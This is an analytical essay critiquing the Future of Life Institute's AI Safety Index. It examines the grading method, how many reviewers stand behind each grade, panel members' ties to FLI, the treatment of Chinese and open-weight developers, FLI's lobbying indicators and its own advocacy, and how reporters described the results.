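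According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also said he would support a pause. Their support depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time and on identical terms that others could verify. None of the companies offered to pause first, and they did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

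These conditions suggest that the companies worry more about losing ground to competitors than about a poor grade. A ranking can still influence them where improvement takes little effort, such as answering a survey or publishing a policy. A company that stopped work on a leading model while rivals continued would give up far more, and would gain at most a higher grade from the index.

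## Disputes over the method, the panel and the publisher

A company can reasonably ignore a grade if the index measures the wrong thing or the graders are unfair. Two graded companies, Google DeepMind and Mistral, have publicly objected to FLI's method. Google DeepMind complained of missing evidence but did not name any. FLI itself concedes several weaknesses. The remaining objections follow from FLI's published rules and scores rather than from a named critic's complaint. Outsiders who praised the method have not tested it much either. A United Nations University article called the 2024 process "rigorous", but it largely repeated FLI's own description.

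### Disclosure and safety

The Future of Life Institute admits that a low grade can reflect secrecy as well as poor safety work. It also says in the limitations section of its Winter 2025 report that it may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as safety culture. The index could also overrate a company that writes an impressive policy and ignores it.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open AI models, made a similar complaint about the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard run from Stanford that rates AI developers on how much they disclose. EleutherAI objected that an earlier edition rewarded long documents that were more useful as marketing than as research. GPT-4 earned half the points on methods and model basics, although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it built the model.

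The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gives every company's score in all six domains, so a reader can roughly test how much disclosure affects the ranking by leaving out information sharing and averaging the other five. Only xAI and Meta change places. The test doesn't settle the question, because other domains also depend on documents. For example, a company that publishes no safety framework gives reviewers little to grade in that domain.

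Current harms is a better test, since it relies partly on benchmarks that outsiders run. The table compares the two rankings for Winter 2025.

| | Overall rank (score) | Current harms rank (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.67) | 1 (2.43) |
| OpenAI | 2 (2.31) | 3 (1.77) |
| Google DeepMind | 3 (2.08) | 2 (2.10) |
| xAI | 4 (1.17) | 8 (0.57) |
| Z.ai | 5 (1.12) | 7 (1.00) |
| Meta | 6 (1.10) | 6 (1.33) |
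| DeepSeek | 7 (1.02) | 4 (1.67) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 8 (0.98) | 5 (1.43) |

The same three companies lead both columns, so disclosure alone probably doesn't explain their advantage. The order of the other five almost reverses, and DeepSeek comes within 0.10 points of OpenAI. The overall ranks of these five are not very reliable, especially since only 0.19 points separate fourth place from eighth. Current harms is also an imperfect measure. It includes watermarking, which Chinese law requires, and one reviewer warned that companies sometimes game the benchmarks.

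In the University of York's *CfAA Director responds to review of AI safety practices* (2024), John McDermid, who directs the university's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, found the index's low grades unsurprising because the companies' safety frameworks emphasized testing finished models over designing them to be safe. He also called for a stronger "science of evaluation". If the available tests are immature, a good grade for risk assessment shows that a company runs and reports them well, but not that its model is safe.

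At least one reviewer seems to agree. In Summer 2025 she gave Anthropic her highest grade for risk assessment, but had "very low confidence" that companies were detecting dangerous capabilities in time. She complained that the companies rarely explained how a particular test related to a particular risk.

McDermid also distinguished general-purpose online tools from AI that controls physical systems, such as vehicles. He wanted the physical systems to have several layers of protection that do not rely on frontier AI. FLI gives each company one overall grade, however customers use its models, so a buyer in aviation learns little from the grade.

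### How many people are behind a grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lets reviewers weight the indicators themselves so that they can emphasize what they consider most important. On its Summer 2025 web page, FLI admits that this freedom is in tension with consistency, and says it keeps individual grades confidential "to ensure candid assessment". The objection to this confidentiality is that outsiders cannot tell how many reviewers gave a grade, or whether a C reflects agreement or the average of an A and an F.

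The published scores suggest that some domains had very few reviewers. In four of the six domains in Summer 2025, every score is a multiple of 0.05, as the average of two reviewers' grades would be. The existential safety scores, such as 0.67 and 0.33, fit three reviewers. In information sharing, all seven scores are exact grade points, so one reviewer could have set them. Larger groups could have produced the same scores, but only by coincidence or close agreement.

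With so few graders, one opinion can change a company's letter grade. If three reviewers graded existential safety, OpenAI's F would have become a D- if any one of them had graded it a step higher. The Winter 2025 edition addressed the worst cases by requiring at least three grades per domain. Its scores are consistent with three reviewers grading current harms and six grading each of risk assessment and safety frameworks. FLI could go further by publishing the number and range of grades for each domain, without naming the reviewers.

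Another objection is that FLI rewards companies for answering its own survey. The direct reward is small. In the two latest editions, the survey is one of ten indicators in information sharing, so with equal weights it accounts for a sixtieth of the overall score. Getting an A+ instead of an F on it would raise a company's overall score by about 0.07 points. In the Summer 2025 edition, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not answer the survey. Anthropic still got an A- in information sharing, and Google DeepMind got a B, the same grade as OpenAI, which had answered.

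A company probably gains more indirectly from answering the survey, because its answers also provide evidence for other indicators, especially those on whistleblowing. That seems fair, since this credit is for information about its practices.

### Other rankings as a check

SaferAI ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI just behind in its July 2025 ratings of safety frameworks. FLI's panel ranked the same two companies first and second in its safety frameworks domain, with scores of 2.15 and 2.00. But the two reports overlapped, and FLI attributes the differences in scoring to the weights its reviewers chose. The match therefore shows only that the panel reached a similar view of the two leaders from much the same analysis. SaferAI's ratings cover only the frameworks, so they cannot confirm the grades in the other five domains.

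The Stanford index is more separate from FLI's. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) places Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta in the bottom half of the companies it covers, and the same three finished last in FLI's Winter 2025 edition. But the Stanford index measures transparency, so this agreement would also be expected if FLI's ranking largely reflected disclosure.

### Chinese companies

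FLI concedes that its method is "Western-centric." The method emphasizes self-governance and information sharing, which FLI says are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. Companies that already face binding rules also have less reason to write voluntary policies, and language barriers may hide some of the evidence.

These changes did not settle how much credit a company should get for obeying the law. In its Summer 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute noted that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than "independent safety leadership". It described leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

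This is in tension with Tegmark's comment on the Summer 2025 results that the only solution is "legally binding safety standards". The two views are compatible if China's rules do not cover the subject of the criticism, loss of control over highly advanced AI. In areas that Chinese law does cover, a company may still lose marks for not publishing a voluntary policy.

### Open-weight models

Mistral made the most direct challenge of any graded company, telling Axios in July 2026 that the index's approach penalizes open-source efforts such as its own. It argued that businesses can build the safety controls they need into its models because the models are open-weight. It also said that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone is itself a risk. The Axios article includes no reply from FLI.

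The record partly supports Mistral. One indicator assesses whether a company stops users from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, and stopping them is much harder once anyone can download the model. In Summer 2025 the panel criticized Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek for releasing their model weights, and the Winter report advised Meta to be more cautious about doing so. The panel has also recognized that people who run a model on their own machines get the highest level of privacy.

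Still, openness explains little of Mistral's last place. The fine-tuning indicator is one of nine in current harms. If the indicators are weighted equally, a top mark instead of an F would add only 0.08 points to Mistral's overall score, which was 0.37 points short of a D-. Mistral had no published safety framework, performed poorly on safety benchmarks and did not answer the survey. It could have fixed all three problems without closing its models. Openness does not prevent disclosure either, since the five open-weight developers in Stanford's 2025 transparency index outscored the eight closed ones in every domain.

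Mistral's point about power is stronger. FLI's position on AI, as summarized on its *Past volunteers* page, lists concentration of power among the large-scale risks it opposes, but none of the 37 indicators in the 2026 edition measures that risk. FLI acknowledges in the report that the current harms domain misses this and several other harms because they are difficult to quantify. A company that believes openness reduces concentration of power can therefore lose marks for releasing weights without gaining any for the benefit it claims.

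### Who sits on the panel

Eleven people have graded at least one edition, and four of them have graded all four.

| Reviewer | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger, University of Montreal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tegan Maharaj, HEC Montréal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sneha Revanur, Encode | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell, UC Berkeley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
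| Jessica Newman, UC Berkeley | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Yoshua Bengio, University of Montreal | Yes | – | – | – |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Carnegie Mellon | Yes | – | – | – |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell, MIT | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Sharon Li, University of Wisconsin-Madison | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Yi Zeng, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Robert Trager, University of Oxford | – | – | – | Yes |

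The Future of Life Institute said that the first edition's reviewers were volunteers and that it had favoured academics over people from industry to reduce potential conflicts of interest. It disclosed that Kasirzadeh had been a visiting researcher at Google. For later editions, it said it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest", but its account of the method does not define a conflict.

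FLI's approach makes the panel fairly independent of the graded companies, but two panelists have had ties to FLI itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) page records a $250,000 grant for general support to Encode, the campaign group that Revanur founded and leads. The grant also appears in the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants*, so FLI has not hidden it, but Revanur's biographies in the index do not mention it. An undated OECD profile, *Jessica Cussins*, lists Newman as an AI policy specialist at FLI. She may have left that role before the index began, since the profile gives what appears to be an older version of her Berkeley title.

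Neither tie shows that a grade was unfair, and FLI had no obvious financial interest in which company came first. But readers who see the words "independent panel" would want to know about such ties. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) handled this better. It disclosed beneath the author list that Klyman had started a job at Google, that the team had finalized every score before then, and that a colleague had independently reviewed his work.

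### Diversity of opinion

A panel without financial ties could still favour one side. Russell and Bengio both signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, FLI's 2023 open letter. In its biographies, FLI says that Krueger works to reduce the risk of human extinction through advocacy as well as research, and initiated a well-known 2023 statement on that risk. Revanur's organisation campaigns for AI regulation.

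Some leaders of the companies being graded share these reviewers' concern about extinction. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement, lists Russell as a signatory alongside Anthropic's president, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer and a co-founder of xAI. Support for a pause or strict regulation is more contentious, and more directly relevant to how a reviewer might judge a company's lobbying.

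Panel members also care about more immediate risks. Maharaj runs a lab on ecological risk and responsible AI, and her public comment on the Winter 2025 edition was about surveillance, suicide and psychosis linked to chatbots. Encode also works on algorithmic bias. One unnamed reviewer complained in the Winter edition that no company assessed environmental risks, and another in Summer 2026 called the usual focus of risk assessments "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

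Judging by their biographies, none of the reviewers is known for arguing that catastrophic risks are exaggerated or that open-weight release makes AI safer. Adding such a reviewer might change the companies' grades more than their ranking. For example, leaving existential safety out of the Summer 2025 average raises every score but keeps all seven companies in the same order. FLI, not the panel, decided that this domain should make up a sixth of the grade.

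### A campaigner as publisher

FLI was campaigning for limits on AI development long before it published the index. Its March 2023 letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced models, and its October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In February 2026 it announced Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules. Headlines in FLI's newsletter also mention a new AI litigation hub and an amicus brief (a submission by an outside party) in the New York Times' case against OpenAI, one of the graded companies.

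The index and the campaigning are also closely linked inside the organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* page lists Sabina Nong, who presented the Winter results with Tegmark, in the policy team alongside the government affairs staff. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which led the campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, supported FLI's research on the quality of those policies for the 2026 edition.

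The strongest analytical objection is that FLI wants AI regulation and grades companies on whether they support it. In Summer 2025, when lobbying still counted heavily towards the governance grade, the panel credited both Anthropic and xAI's chief executive for supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and marked down three companies for opposing safety laws. After FLI moved the lobbying indicator out of that domain, the governance grades shifted in a way that appears to support the objection.

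| | Position noted by the panel | Governance, Summer 2025 | Governance, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Partly endorsed SB 1047 | A- | B- |
| xAI | Chief executive supported SB 1047 | C- | D |
| OpenAI | Lobbied against safety laws | C- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Lobbied against safety laws | D | C- |
| Meta | Lobbied against safety laws | D- | D |

The lobbying indicator probably made a real difference to the earlier grades. Grades fell for both companies that had gained from it and rose for all three that had lost from it. Other things changed at the same time, including the panel's membership and what Google DeepMind disclosed about whistleblowing. But Anthropic also disclosed more about whistleblowing, and its grade still fell.

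Leaving the whole governance domain out of the Summer 2025 average does not change any company's rank, but it reduces Anthropic's lead over OpenAI from 0.55 points to 0.26.

If voluntary measures are not enough, grading lobbying is defensible, because a company that blocks safety laws makes AI more dangerous however good its own policies are. Someone who thinks SB 1047 was a bad law would see no safety failure in opposing it, and would conclude that part of the governance grade measures agreement with FLI. Tegmark's use of the results also risks being circular, because he cites them as proof that regulation is necessary when companies lost marks for resisting it. His conclusion gets some support from the low marks in the other domains, but none from those for lobbying.

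The indicator on the October 2025 statement is harder to defend. The panel can judge lobbying by its likely effect on safety laws, but this indicator records whether a company has endorsed FLI's own proposal. With equal weights, it directly determines only a sixtieth of the overall score, the same as the survey. FLI would lose very little by removing it, and doing so would answer an obvious charge of bias.

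### What reporters told readers about FLI

Several reporters gave readers some idea of FLI's views on AI. In December 2024 TIME mentioned the pause letter and its 30,000 signatories. Axios also mentioned the letter a year later, noting that Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, had signed it.

Kachwala's Reuters story was less clear. It described FLI as a nonprofit that has "raised concerns" about intelligent machines and mentioned Musk's early support, but not that his company was among those graded. It also reported that a group including Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio had called in October for a ban on superintelligence, but did not mention that FLI had organized the call or that Bengio had served on the first panel. Cumming's press release may have contributed to the first of these omissions. It promoted the October statement, and the signature of Z.ai's chief executive, without identifying the statement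 as FLI's, although the full report did.

Axios gave the fullest disclosure of FLI's and the panel's views in July 2026, reporting that FLI has "long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk" and that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. But neither Axios article nor the Reuters story mentioned that a company's position on regulation, or its support for FLI's statement, could affect its grade.
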